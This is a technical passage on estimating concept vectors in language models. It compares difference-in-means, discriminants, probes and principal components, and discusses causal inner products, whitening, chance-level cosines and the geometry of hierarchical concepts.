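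The two estimators agree when the groups have equal, spherical covariances, as Braun notes. Otherwise, the angle between them can be larger the more the noise variance differs across directions. If the largest variance is 9 times the smallest, as it is here, the estimates can be up to 53 degrees apart, and if it is 100 times the smallest, up to 79 degrees.

The discriminant separates the groups better than the difference of means does, but that doesn't make it a better vector for steering. Adding the difference of means, (4, 0), to each activation without the concept produces exactly the four activations with it. Adding a positive multiple of the discriminant, (5, −4), also lowers the second coordinate, in which the groups don't differ.

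### A concept without an opposite

Many concepts, such as animal, have no natural opposite. Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, estimate a vector for such a concept from its words alone. They take the unembedding vectors of the whole vocabulary, subtract the mean and apply whitening, a linear change of coordinates that gives the vocabulary equal variance in every direction. If m is the mean of the transformed vectors for the concept's words and Σ is their covariance, the estimate takes two steps:

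u = Σ⁺m / ‖Σ⁺m‖
v = (u·m) u

The pseudo-inverse Σ⁺ inverts Σ in the directions in which the words vary and gives zero in all others. The first step is a discriminant in which the vocabulary mean, now at zero, replaces the second group. This discriminant favours directions along which the concept's words have large and nearly equal inner products. The preference for equal inner products comes from a theorem in the paper. If a vector for animal had a larger inner product with "dog" than with "cat", adding it to an activation would make animals more likely but also favour dogs over cats.

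The second step sets the vector's length. The discriminant criterion does not determine the length, since (5, −4) and (50, −40) maximise it equally well, but Park and colleagues need one because they subtract concept vectors from one another to study hierarchies. If the four activations with the concept in the example were word vectors, and the origin were the vocabulary mean, v would be about (2.44, −1.95). A word's inner product with v, divided by the squared length of v, then averages exactly 1 over the words used to estimate v. This average is 1 by construction, so testing the vector requires new words.

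The team ran this test on Gemma-2B, using 593 noun and 364 verb categories from WordNet with at least 50 words each. They estimated each vector from 70% of a category's words and held out the rest. For most noun categories, the held-out words scored close to 1 on average, and random words scored close to 0. When the team shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out words also scored close to 0. So the high scores depend on the words' meanings and aren't just a consequence of fitting a vector in a large space.

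### Logistic probes

A logistic probe models the probability that an activation h has the concept as

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b))).

Training chooses w and b to minimise the cross-entropy, which is the average over all examples of −log p for those with the concept and −log(1 − p) for those without it. The concept vector is w. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same covariance, the direction of w converges to the discriminant direction as the number of examples grows.

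With few examples the two usually differ. If some direction separates the training examples perfectly, the loss has no minimum, because making w longer along that direction always lowers it. Researchers therefore penalise the length of w or stop training early, and both choices affect its direction. In the example, training without a penalty slowly turns w towards (2, −1), the direction with the widest gap between the groups. That direction is 27 degrees from the difference in means and 12 degrees from the discriminant. It depends only on the four activations at the edge of the gap, whereas the difference in means depends on all eight.

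### Principal components and likelihoods

Two further estimators use the differences between paired examples, δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. The first takes the principal component of these differences, the direction in which they vary most. *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes a procedure that first subtracts the mean of the differences. That mean is the difference-in-means vector, so subtracting it removes whatever all the pairs have in common. The principal component can still recover the concept if the pairs differ mainly in how strongly they express it, but otherwise it recovers whatever else they mainly differ in. If we pair the activations in the example in all 16 ways, the component is (1, 1), the direction of the noise.

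Reversing the order of a random half of the pairs helps, because the mean difference is then close to zero and subtracting it removes little. The component now lies about 23 degrees from the difference in means, tilted towards the noise, unlike the discriminant, which tilts away from it. The component's sign is arbitrary because a direction and its negative have the same variance, so fixing the sign requires labelled examples.

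The other estimator uses maximum likelihood. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, rescale each difference to a unit vector xᵢ and assume that these vectors follow a von Mises-Fisher distribution. This is a simple counterpart of the normal distribution for points on a sphere, with density proportional to exp(κ m·x), where m is the mean direction and κ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it. The log-likelihood of k differences is κ m·(x₁ + … + xₖ) plus a term that doesn't contain m, so it is largest when m points along the sum:

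v ∝ δ₁/‖δ₁‖ + … + δₖ/‖δₖ‖

The only change from difference-in-means is that every pair counts equally, however long its difference. In a second version, Nguyen and Leng measure the lengths ‖δᵢ‖ with the covariance of the token vectors. This changes the pairs' weights but, unlike the discriminant, doesn't correct for correlated noise.

The example gives six directions for one concept, here scaled to length 1. The last three rows use all 16 pairings.

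| Estimator | Direction | Angle from difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | (1, 0) | 0° |
| Discriminant, λ = 0 | (0.78, −0.62) | −39° |
| Logistic probe, no penalty | (0.89, −0.45) | −27° |
| Von Mises-Fisher | (0.98, −0.20) | −12° |
| Principal component, half the pairs reversed | (0.92, 0.38) | +23° |
| Principal component, mean difference removed | (0.71, 0.71) | +45° |

Real models show a similar grouping. For truthfulness and utility in LLaMA-2 chat models, Nguyen and Leng found that both likelihood vectors were close to the difference in means and much further from the principal component. In a steering test at the last layer of LLaMA-2-7B, their male-to-female vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king", while the principal component made it less likely. The principal component for upper case also had the opposite of its intended effect. A wrong sign could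 explain these two failures but not a third, in which the French-to-Spanish component changed capitalisation. The steering tests did not include difference-in-means, which would probably have done about as well as the likelihood vector because the two directions are similar.

### More dimensions than examples

A mean in 4,096 dimensions has 4,096 entries to estimate, but a covariance matrix has about 8.4 million distinct ones. With 100 examples in each group, Σ₊ + Σ₋ has nonzero variance in at most 198 of the 4,096 dimensions, so it has no inverse. The criterion's ratio is also normally infinite along some directions, because the examples within each group coincide there while the group means differ. Such a direction separates the training examples perfectly but partly reflects accidents of the sample. A logistic probe can likewise fit any labels, even random ones, when there are no more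 than 4,097 examples in general position, so its training accuracy is uninformative.

The term λI solves the first problem by adding variance λ in every direction. It also turns the discriminant towards the difference in means. In the example, the angle between them is 39 degrees at λ = 0, 22 degrees at λ = 10 and 5 degrees at λ = 90. A researcher can choose the λ that gives the best accuracy on new examples, and should report it because it partly determines the vector.

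Park and colleagues use Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, which replaces the sample covariance with a weighted average of itself and a multiple of the identity, with the weight computed from the data. Their smallest categories have about 35 training words in a 2,048-dimensional space, so the sample covariance has nonzero variance in at most 34 directions. The shrunk matrix has the same variance in every other direction. For a small category, the estimate is therefore proportional to the plain mean, except with less weight in those 34 directions.

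As with averages over a few stories, a vector estimated from a small sample can classify well but have an unreliable direction, and the problem seems to be worse for probes. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (Said, Oguntade and colleagues, 2026) compared probes with difference-in-means on pleased versus annoyed messages in English, Hausa and Yoruba, using 60 pairs of messages split into halves by topic. In one Gemma 4 model, a probe at the chosen layer classified every English test message correctly, but the weights of probes trained on the two halves had a cosine of only 0.68, compared with 0.88 for difference-in-means.

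Difference-in-means was the more stable estimator in all 23 combinations of model, language and token position, although the uncertainty interval for the gap excluded zero in only 17. The comparison somewhat favours difference-in-means, because the team chose the layers for its stability and used one fixed penalty for the probes. Stability also doesn't show that a vector represents the intended concept. For Yoruba in the AfroLlama model, vectors averaged over all tokens at layer 2 agreed at 0.94, but their cosine with a vector for sentence length was 0.997.

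### Gender and profession in BERT

A concept with several values, such as profession, needs several directions, so an estimator returns a subspace. In *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026) compared five estimators of such subspaces, using activations from BERT, an older model trained to fill in missing words, on short biographies with labels for 28 professions and two genders. They estimated each subspace on one part of the data, trained linear probes on a second and tested them on a third.

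Their framework has four measures. Retention is how accurately a probe predicts the concept from inside its subspace, and leakage is how accurately it does so after removal of the subspace. Purity is a probe's error on another concept inside the subspace, and interference is its error on that concept after the removal. For the profession subspace, with gender as the other concept, the results in per cent were:

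| Estimator | Retention | Leakage | Purity | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 77.7 | 63.8 | 13.5 | 0.8 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 76.0 | 63.0 | 26.6 | 0.8 |
| Class centroids | 72.2 | 29.8 | 0.8 | 14.8 |
| LEACE | 76.0 | 30.0 | 26.6 | 15.1 |
| Full activation space | 74.7 | – | – | 0.9 |
| Guessing the commonest label | – | 30.0 | 46.5 | – |

The fifth estimator, based on the covariance between activations and labels, performed almost exactly like the centroids.

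A probe predicts profession about as well from each of these subspaces as from the full space, but removing them has very different effects. A probe still predicted profession with 63% accuracy after the discriminant subspace was removed, but did no better than guessing after the centroid subspace was removed. The two-dimensional example shows the same pattern. Removing the direction (5, −4) leaves a coordinate in which the group means are still 2.5 apart, while removing the difference-in-means direction leaves only the second coordinate, which takes the same four values in both groups.

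The centroid subspace has a different weakness. A probe can predict gender from it with an error of only 0.8%, probably because the share of women differs greatly between some professions in the biographies, so the differences between their means include a gender difference. The overlap between profession and gender therefore depends on the estimator as well as the model.

LEACE, a method for erasing concepts, combines the two approaches by removing the differences between class means but reading the concept along discriminant directions. This explains why its retention and purity match the discriminant's, while its leakage and interference are close to those of the centroids. Naowarat and colleagues rate it best overall. LEACE guarantees zero leakage on its training data, but on new recordings in the speech model HuBERT, speech sounds could still be identified with 29.6% accuracy, compared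 with 7.8% for guessing.

The variety of examples mattered as well as their number. In a 40-dimensional subspace estimated from 40 speakers, a probe identified 40 other speakers with 49% accuracy, compared with 80% in the full space. Estimating the subspace from 1,172 speakers raised accuracy to 61%.

### Detection and steering in AxBench

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested estimators on generative language models. They used 500 concepts at each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 144 training texts per concept, half of them expressing it. For detection, each method had to identify the concept in about 72 new texts, some of which used a related word in a different sense. For steering, they added each vector to the model's activations while it answered general instructions. A judging model rated each response from 0 to 2 on the concept's presence, relevance to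 the instruction and fluency, and the score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. They tuned each vector's strength on half of the instructions and scored it on the other half.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Logistic probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Principal component of differences between random texts | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Principal component of texts with the concept | 0.652 | 0.105 |
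| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

In AxBench, difference-in-means and the probe were equally good at detection, but difference-in-means scored more than twice as high at steering. The two principal-component methods did worse at detection, partly because neither uses labels to compare texts with and without the concept. AxBench did not include linear discriminant analysis, so it doesn't show whether correcting for covariance would have improved detection.

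Sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of directions without labels, also scored poorly in AxBench. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) showed in *Steering LLMs?* that they scored poorly partly because of how the benchmark chose directions from the dictionary. With supervised selection, the autoencoders steered nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of fine-tuning. This result doesn't affect the comparison between means and probes.

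The probes may steer weakly because later layers respond less to probe directions. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measured how much a small step along a vector changes the outputs of four models. Across 50 concepts, the change was 26% larger for difference-in-means vectors than for probe vectors. Restricting probe training to directions that affect the output improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, while detection fell by only 3%.

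Difference-in-means is therefore a sensible default for steering, and for detection with about a hundred examples. A discriminant or a probe is worth trying for detection when the noise is strongly correlated and there are enough examples to test on new data whether it improves on difference-in-means. The estimator of Park and colleagues suits concepts defined by a list of words, and the likelihood estimator suits pairs of very uneven length. There is little reason to use a principal component if labels are available.

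### The angle between two concepts

Suppose a second concept in the two-dimensional example has a difference in means of (0, 4) and the same noise. The two difference-in-means vectors, (4, 0) and (0, 4), are orthogonal. The two discriminants point along (5, −4) and (−4, 5), which are nearly opposite, with a cosine of −0.98 (167 degrees). Both angles are correct. The first compares how the average activation changes with each concept, and the second compares the best directions for detecting the concepts in this noise. A statement that two concepts are orthogonal or opposed is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the estimator.

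The estimator also affects how close the vectors are to being linearly dependent. When scaled to length 1, the difference-in-means vectors have a Gram determinant of 1, and the discriminants have one of about 0.05. Both pairs are still linearly independent. The discriminants are independent exactly when the differences in means are, because each discriminant is a difference in means multiplied by the same invertible matrix.

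This guarantee does not hold when each concept has its own covariance matrix. For example, the vectors for hot − warm, warm − cold and hot − cold are linearly dependent, but multiplying each by the inverse of its own covariance matrix will usually make them independent. Separately trained probes can hide the dependence in the same way. Differences in means, or discriminants with one covariance matrix for the whole set, are safer for testing whether a set of concepts forms a basis. Pooling the examples of all concepts also gives a better estimate of that matrix.

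## Choosing an inner product before calling concepts orthogonal

Orthogonality depends on the choice of inner product. Researchers usually use the ordinary dot product. For unembedding vectors, the model's outputs don't support this choice, because a model could store these vectors at quite different angles and still produce the same token probabilities.

### Same outputs, different angles

To show this, Park and colleagues transform both vectors in the score λ(x)·γ(y). Take any invertible matrix A and any fixed vector β, and replace the vectors by

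g(y) = Aγ(y) + β
l(x) = A⁻ᵀλ(x).

The new score is

l(x)·g(y) = λ(x)·γ(y) + l(x)·β.

The matrix A cancels in the first term. The second term is the same for every token, so it cancels when the model turns scores into probabilities. The training objective depends only on these probabilities, so it has the same value for every version.

As an invented example, let the vector for gender be (1, 0) and the vector for language (English to French) be (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. Multiplying both by the matrix A with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) leaves gender at (1, 0) and moves language to (0, 1), making them orthogonal. Activations are multiplied by the inverse transpose of A, which moves the activation (2, 3) to (2, 5). Its inner products with gender and language are 2 and 5 before and after the change.

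Yao and colleagues accept that the angles in a trained model are facts about that model, but they point out that these facts may hold only for that training run. A broader claim requires showing that the angles recur in other runs. Part of the freedom to change the angles also exists inside the architecture of models such as LLaMA-2. Just before the unembedding, it multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a learned weight. Doubling one of these weights and halving the matching entry of every unembedding vector changes the angles but none of the outputs.

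### Causal separability

Park and colleagues therefore use the meanings of concepts to choose an inner product. Two concepts are causally separable if an output exists for every combination of their values. Language and gender are causally separable because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. English⇒French and English⇒Russian are not, because a word can't switch to French and to Russian at once. The definition depends only on which outputs are possible, not on how often they occur. If most French texts were about men, a probe for French might also pick up gender, but the two concepts would still be causally separable.

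A causal inner product is any inner product under which every causally separable pair of concepts is orthogonal. Concepts whose meanings constrain each other, such as dog and animal, are not causally separable, since every dog is an animal. The definition places no condition on the angle between such concepts.

The main result about causal inner products concerns steering, which means adding a vector s to an activation. At the last layer, this changes the log-odds between two tokens by the inner product of s with the difference of their unembedding vectors. A steering vector for gender should shift the odds between "king" and "queen" but not between "king" and "roi". So s needs a positive inner product with the gender vector and a zero inner product with the vector of every concept separable from gender. In the example above, s = (1, −1) meets both conditions. Adding the gender vector (1,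 0) instead would also make French more likely.

Any inner product can be written as uᵀMv, where M is a symmetric matrix. Park and colleagues prove in their unification theorem that if the inner product is causal, the steering vector for a concept with unembedding vector γ_W is Mγ_W, up to length. In the example, M has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), so the unembedding vector (1, 0) gives the steering vector (1, −1). Multiplying the unembedding vectors by M^(1/2) and the activations by its inverse makes each concept's reading and steering vectors coincide. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) also starts from a space that unembedding vectors and activations share in this way.

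The theorem requires d − 1 separable concepts whose vectors complete a basis with γ_W. Mγ_W satisfies the conditions for a steering vector because its inner product with each separable concept's vector is zero, but with fewer concepts, vectors in other directions might satisfy them too. Each separable concept contributes one equation, and it takes d − 1 independent equations to narrow d dimensions to a single line.

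### The whitening formula

To find M without listing thousands of concepts, Park and colleagues add a statistical assumption. If one draws a token uniformly from the vocabulary, learning that it is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. They assume that the inner products of a random token's vector with the steering vectors of two separable concepts are independent, although their proof only needs them to be uncorrelated. If there are also d mutually separable concepts whose vectors form a basis, the inverse covariance matrix Cov(γ)⁻¹ makes those vectors orthogonal. In practice one whitens the unembedding vectors,

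g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2)(γ(y) − E[γ]),

where E[γ] is the mean over the vocabulary, and then uses ordinary inner products.

Other matrices would also make the concept vectors orthogonal. Making d vectors orthogonal imposes d(d − 1)/2 conditions, but a symmetric d × d matrix has d(d + 1)/2 free entries. That leaves d free parameters, one scaling factor for each concept axis. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for choosing these factors and set them all to 1.

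Inner products that all make separable concepts orthogonal can still give different cosines between related concepts. Suppose that after whitening, gender is (1, 0), language is (0, 1), and a third concept, not separable from either, is (1, 1). The third concept's cosine with gender is 0.71. Stretching the first axis by a factor of 3 keeps gender and language orthogonal but raises this cosine to 0.95. Whitened cosines between synonyms, or between a category and its members, therefore depend partly on a conventional choice of inner product.

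### Could natural concepts meet the premise?

The whitening result assumes more than the unification theorem does, because it requires all d concepts to be separable from one another. LLaMA-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the result would require 4,096 such concepts.

Under a causal inner product, mutually separable concepts are orthogonal to each other, so a d-dimensional space can hold at most d of them. If a model with 4,096 dimensions had vectors for 5,000 concepts that all vary freely, no causal inner product would exist for it. For mutually separable concepts to also form a basis, the largest set of them would have to contain exactly 4,096 members in LLaMA-2-7B and exactly 2,048 in Gemma-2B, although both models process the same English. Each model might represent only as many freely varying concepts as it has dimensions, but someone would have to show that.

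Many natural concepts also fail the definition. Topics tend to exclude each other, since a word for a dog is not a word for a chair. On a strict reading, even gender and past tense fail, because "queen" has no past tense, so not every combination has an output. The theorem also covers only concepts with two contrasting values, so it excludes concepts such as animal, which Park and colleagues treat in their later paper on categories.

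The premise is therefore best treated as an idealisation. Whether whitening brings out the structure of real concepts is a question for experiments.

### The experiment on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested their theory in 2023 on LLaMA-2-7B. They took 22 concepts, such as noun⇒plural and country⇒capital, from Gladkova and colleagues' analogy test, and added four language pairs and a contrast between common and rare synonyms, such as "bad" and "terrible". Each concept vector was the mean difference over 4 to 63 word pairs.

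Both words in a pair had to be single tokens. "Princess" was unusable because the model splits it into "prin" and "cess". Some single-token words added noise because they are also parts of other words. The French "est" (east), for example, is the first token of "estuary".

The team compared each pair's difference with a concept vector computed from the remaining pairs. For 26 of the 27 concepts, the differences aligned with the vector much better than differences between random words did. The exception was thing⇒part (bus, seats).

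Park and colleagues then computed the whitened inner product for each pair of the 27 vectors. Most were close to zero. The larger values formed blocks, one for the ten concepts about verbs and another for the four language pairs. Capitalisation also overlapped with every language pair except French⇒Spanish. They suggest that this reflects spelling rules, since German capitalises all nouns.

In the steering experiments, Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W was added to the final activation for prompts such as "Long live the". The gender vector made "queen" more likely relative to "king" and left the likelihood of "King" relative to "king" almost unchanged. At the largest strength tested on this prompt, "king" was no longer among the five most likely tokens.

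The experiment could not test the premise about a basis because it used only 27 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. The vectors also weren't chosen to be linearly independent. They include all six pairwise differences between four verb forms and four of the six between four languages. If each form and language had used the same words in every pair, each group would span only three dimensions, and the 27 vectors would span at most 23.

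### Near-zero cosines by chance

Satvik Golechha and colleagues raised the main objection to this evidence. As Yao and colleagues summarise it, vectors in high dimensions are usually nearly orthogonal anyway, and whitening can also make them so. Lee and colleagues also consider the evidence weaker because researchers found that even random concepts are nearly orthogonal.

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is typically about 1/√d in magnitude. If we rotate the space so that one direction lies along the first axis, the cosine is the first coordinate of the unit vector along the other. The squares of that vector's d coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/d, which corresponds to a typical coordinate size of about 1/√d.

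| Dimensions | Typical chance cosine | Range for 95% of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.10 | −0.20 to 0.20 |
| 2,048 | 0.022 | −0.043 to 0.043 |
| 4,096 | 0.016 | −0.031 to 0.031 |

In 4,096 dimensions, about two thirds of random pairs of directions are within 0.9 degrees of a right angle. Twenty-seven random directions form 351 pairs, and the largest cosine among them would be only about 0.05. Park and colleagues plotted their results as a heatmap with a colour scale up to 1, where values this small look the same as zero.

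The table assumes that the random vectors vary equally in all directions. Unembedding vectors and activations usually vary much more in some directions than in others, which makes the cosines expected by chance larger. If nearly all the variation is spread evenly over 100 directions, the chance level is about 0.1, even in a space with 4,096 dimensions. Whitening equalises the variation and so lowers the chance level to 1/√d.

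For the tokens themselves, whitening practically fixes the average. With k tokens, the table of inner products between whitened token vectors is k times a projection matrix of rank d, and the squared entries of such a matrix always add up to d. If the whitened vectors have similar lengths, the root-mean-square cosine between two tokens is therefore about

√((1 − d/k)/d).

With 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions, the root-mean-square cosine between whitened token vectors is about 0.015. It would be the same for an untrained model, or for a trained model with its token vectors shuffled. With four tokens in three dimensions, whitening makes every cosine exactly −1/3, whatever the tokens mean. Low average similarity after whitening is therefore not evidence about concepts, and only the pattern of which pairs deviate from the average can be informative.

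### The control that a test needs

A suitable control is to shuffle the unembedding vectors among the tokens and repeat the analysis with the same word lists. Shuffling keeps the covariance, the number of word pairs and any overlap between the lists, but removes the link between vectors and meanings. If separable concepts are no closer to orthogonal than they are after shuffling, their small cosines are not evidence for the theory.

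The same control applies to the blocks in the heatmap. The pairs "accept"/"accepts" and "accept"/"accepted" share a word. If a, b and c are orthogonal vectors of equal length, then b − a and c − a have a cosine of 0.5, because both contain −a. So even random token vectors would produce a block of related verb concepts if the lists shared enough words. The language pairs have the same problem.

Noise also pushes cosines towards zero, and three of the 27 concepts had only four to six word pairs. The agreement between two independent estimates of the same vector measures this noise. If the agreement is 0.43 for both vectors, as it was for some that Scherbakov and colleagues estimated from eight stories per side, a true cosine of 0.5 will be measured as about 0.5 × 0.43 = 0.2. Researchers who report small cosines should report this agreement too.

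### What remains of the evidence

The objection doesn't affect the finding that word pairs for the same concept share a direction. With shuffled vectors, a word pair left out of the average would have a cosine near zero with the concept vector. The objection also doesn't affect a test that Park and colleagues ran on activations. Their French⇒Spanish vector, computed only from word pairs, separated passages of French and Spanish Wikipedia, and the gender vector did not.

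The overlap between capitalisation and language is also hard to attribute to chance. The French⇒German list contains pairs such as "ami" and "Freund", where only the German word has a capital letter. The capitalisation list consists of pairs such as "always" and "Always". The two lists share few words, if any, so shuffled vectors would give a cosine near zero.

The steering result is weaker support than it appears. At the last layer, adding Cov(γ)⁻¹γ_W changes the log-odds between "King" and "king" by the whitened inner product of γ_W with γ(King) − γ(king). The heatmap shows the same kind of quantity, so even by chance, steering one concept should barely affect the others.

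In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) offer a reason why the ordinary inner product might suit language models after all. They analyse a simplified model in which contexts and next tokens both reflect a set of yes-or-no concepts. Each concept has one difference vector for contexts and another for tokens. For part of the training problem, they prove that gradient descent, the usual training method, turns these two vectors towards the same direction. If the two match and the model has learned the correct probabilities, unrelated concepts are orthogonal under the ordinary inner product.

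In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine similarity between the two kinds of difference vector was 0.97 to 0.99. In LLaMA-2 they were much less aligned, though vectors for the same concept were still more aligned than vectors for different concepts. Jiang and colleagues also found that the vectors for different concepts among Park and colleagues' 27 were almost orthogonal without whitening.

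However, Jiang and colleagues found that simulated models with enough dimensions made concepts nearly orthogonal even when the concepts depended on one another. They suggest that this happens because the difference vectors grow long while the inner products between different concepts have to stay small. A cosine near zero may therefore result from training without showing that two concepts are unrelated.

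*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a geometry for concept hierarchies from how often words appear near each other, and finds that geometry in language models. It concludes that the hierarchical structure is real but doesn't require concept directions to be exactly orthogonal.

### What survives a change of coordinates

Yao and colleagues see the dispute as being about which inner product supports the claim of orthogonality. Their audit measures more than rank and angles, and the table lists the measurements that matter most for concept vectors.

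| Measurement | Changes of coordinates that preserve it |
|---|---|
| Linear independence, exact rank, span | Any invertible linear map |
| Whether one subspace contains another | Any invertible linear map |
| Cosines, angles, orthogonality | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
| Nearest neighbours, leading principal components, effective number of dimensions | Rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling |
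| Lengths, distances, the size of a steering step | Rotations and reflections |

Some methods of estimating concept vectors also depend on the inner product. Principal component analysis uses one to compare variances along different directions, and a probe uses one if its training penalises long weight vectors. A difference-in-means vector requires only averaging and subtraction, so a linear change of coordinates transforms it in the same way as the activations.

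An analysis with several steps usually survives only the changes that its most sensitive step survives, but sometimes the steps compensate for each other. Whitening followed by a cosine is such a case. If A transforms the unembedding vectors, their covariance becomes A Cov(γ) Aᵀ, and for two difference vectors u and v

(Au)ᵀ(A Cov(γ) Aᵀ)⁻¹(Av) = uᵀCov(γ)⁻¹v.

Whitened cosines, unlike ordinary cosines, are therefore the same in every version of the model that gives the same outputs, provided that all versions weight the tokens equally. This is a good argument for whitening, and Golechha and colleagues' objection doesn't affect it. A whitened cosine of 0.01 is a well-defined property of the model, but it is also what we would expect by chance.

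The choice of inner product doesn't affect whether concept vectors are linearly independent, and so form a basis of their span. It does affect how close they are to being dependent, which is the more useful measure when estimates are noisy. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.001) are almost parallel, but multiplying the second coordinate by 1,000 turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A claim that concepts are nearly dependent therefore has to specify the coordinates, as does a claim about orthogonality.

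Whether cosines are meaningful also depends on where in the model the vectors come from. An attention head determines how much one token draws on another by taking the inner product of a query vector and a key vector. Multiplying the queries by an invertible matrix and the keys by its inverse transpose leaves every output unchanged, so the cosine between two keys has no fixed meaning. Many current models encode token positions by rotating pairs of coordinates, which restricts the allowed transformations, but the remaining ones can still change angles. These transformations don't affect the activations passed from layer to layer, so Yao and colleagues don't rule out using cosines there.

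### Middle layers

The argument for the causal inner product relies on the formula for next-token scores, so it applies only to the last layer, while most concept vectors come from earlier layers. Cov(γ) measures the spread of the output token vectors, and no theorem connects it with activations in middle layers. Park and colleagues leave extending the argument to those layers for future work.

Working in the middle layers also removes the restriction to single tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park and colleagues' method can't handle a relation such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player, because the name takes several tokens. The paper studies such concepts across the middle layers.

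Researchers can whiten middle-layer activations using their covariance. The resulting cosines no longer depend on the coordinates, but they depend on the texts used to collect the activations, and causal separability no longer justifies the choice of inner product. Whitening also amplifies directions in which the activations barely vary, and estimates of concept vectors may be mostly noise in those directions.

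The control has to change too, because there are no token vectors to shuffle. With paired stories, the control can be to swap the two sides in a random half of the pairs for each concept and recompute the vectors. The swaps cancel most of the concept but keep the spread of the differences, so the cosines between the new vectors show the values expected by chance at that layer.

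## Testing concepts that stand in a hierarchy

The causal inner product places no condition on the angle between the vectors for a category and its members, such as animal and dog. In their paper on categories, Park and colleagues prove that the vector for the narrower concept minus the vector for the broader one is orthogonal to the vector for the broader one. This doesn't settle whether the vectors are linearly independent. In their theory, that depends on which words belong to each category.

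### The vector for a category

In this theory, a category is a set of tokens, such as all the words for animals. One category is subordinate to another if all its words also belong to the other, as with mammals and animals. Adding the vector for animal to an activation must make animal words more likely without changing the relative probabilities within the category, such as how likely a mammal is compared with a bird.

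All animal words must therefore have the same inner product with the animal vector v. The vector must not change choices between other words either, so these also share one value. With a suitable origin for the whitened token vectors g(y) and a suitable length for v, the result is

v·g(y) = ‖v‖² if y is an animal word,
v·g(y) = 0 if it is not.

Park and colleagues expect the inner products in a trained model to scatter around the two values, so they don't expect the model to meet these membership conditions exactly.

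To obtain a single origin that suits all concepts, the theorem also assumes that there are d concepts with linearly independent vectors, enough to form a basis of the whole space. In Gemma-2B, d is 2,048. The team estimated 957 vectors in that model, too few for such a basis, and used the vocabulary mean as the origin.

### Orthogonal steps

Consider the difference between the mammal vector and the animal vector. It has one inner product with all mammal words, another with all other animal words, and zero with everything else. It therefore represents the choice between mammals and other animals. Adding the animal vector must not affect this choice, so under the causal inner product

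v(animal)·(v(mammal) − v(animal)) = 0.

Park and colleagues prove that the animal vector and the difference animal − plant are both orthogonal to the difference bird − mammal. They also prove that, in a chain such as animal, mammal and dog, the step from animal to mammal is orthogonal to the step from mammal to dog.

The vectors in a chain like this are always linearly independent, because the animal vector and the two steps are nonzero and orthogonal to one another.

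The theorems leave the question open once a parent category has several children. Take animal = (2, 0, 0) and three invented pairs of children:

| Mammal and bird | Steps orthogonal to animal | Membership conditions possible | Three vectors independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) | Yes | No | No |
| (2, 2, 0) and (2, −2, 0) | Yes | Yes | No |
| (2, 1, 0) and (2, 0, 1) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

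In the first two rows, the animal vector is the mean of the other two. The first row satisfies all the orthogonality statements but can't satisfy the membership conditions. A mammal word would need an inner product of 4 with animal and 5 with mammal, so its vector would have to begin with (2, 1). Its inner product with bird would then be 3, but the conditions require 0.

The third row does allow suitable words, though a fish word is essential. A mammal word could be at (2, 1, −4), a bird word at (2, −4, 1), the fish word at (2, −4, −4) and all other words at the origin.

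### Simplices

Park and colleagues also prove that the values of a natural category form a simplex. A simplex is a set of k points that spans k − 1 dimensions, such as the three corners of a triangle or the four corners of a tetrahedron. A category is "natural" here if its values exclude one another and the model can produce any mixture of probabilities over them. If mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, any step along that line that changed the probability of fish would also change the odds between mammal and bird.

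If vectors are the corners of a simplex, the differences between one corner and the others are linearly independent, but the corners may not be. For example, three vectors of equal length in a plane, 120 degrees apart, are the corners of a triangle, but they are linearly dependent because they add up to zero.

The children of one parent are linearly independent whenever they form a simplex. By the orthogonality theorem, they all have the same nonzero inner product with the parent. If a weighted sum of the children is zero, its inner product with the parent is zero too, so the weights must add up to zero. The sum can then be rewritten as a weighted sum of the differences between one child and each of the others. In a simplex these differences are linearly independent, so every weight must be zero.

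The parent vector may still depend linearly on its children's vectors. It does exactly when it lies on the line through two children, the plane through three, and so on. In the table's third row, the point closest to the origin on the line through mammal and bird is (2, 0.5, 0.5). The animal vector (2, 0, 0) is closer to the origin than that, so it is not on the line and adds a dimension.

### When a parent is a weighted sum of its children

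The membership conditions lead to a general rule. Divide each concept vector by its squared length. Its inner product with a word is then 1 if the word belongs to the category and 0 if it doesn't. Now suppose that the children partition the parent, so that every word of the parent belongs to exactly one child, and consider

r = v(parent)/‖v(parent)‖² − v₁/‖v₁‖² − … − vₖ/‖vₖ‖².

For a word in the parent category, the first term contributes 1 and exactly one of the others contributes −1. For any other word, all terms contribute 0. The vector r is therefore orthogonal to every token vector, and if the token vectors span the space, r must be zero. This gives

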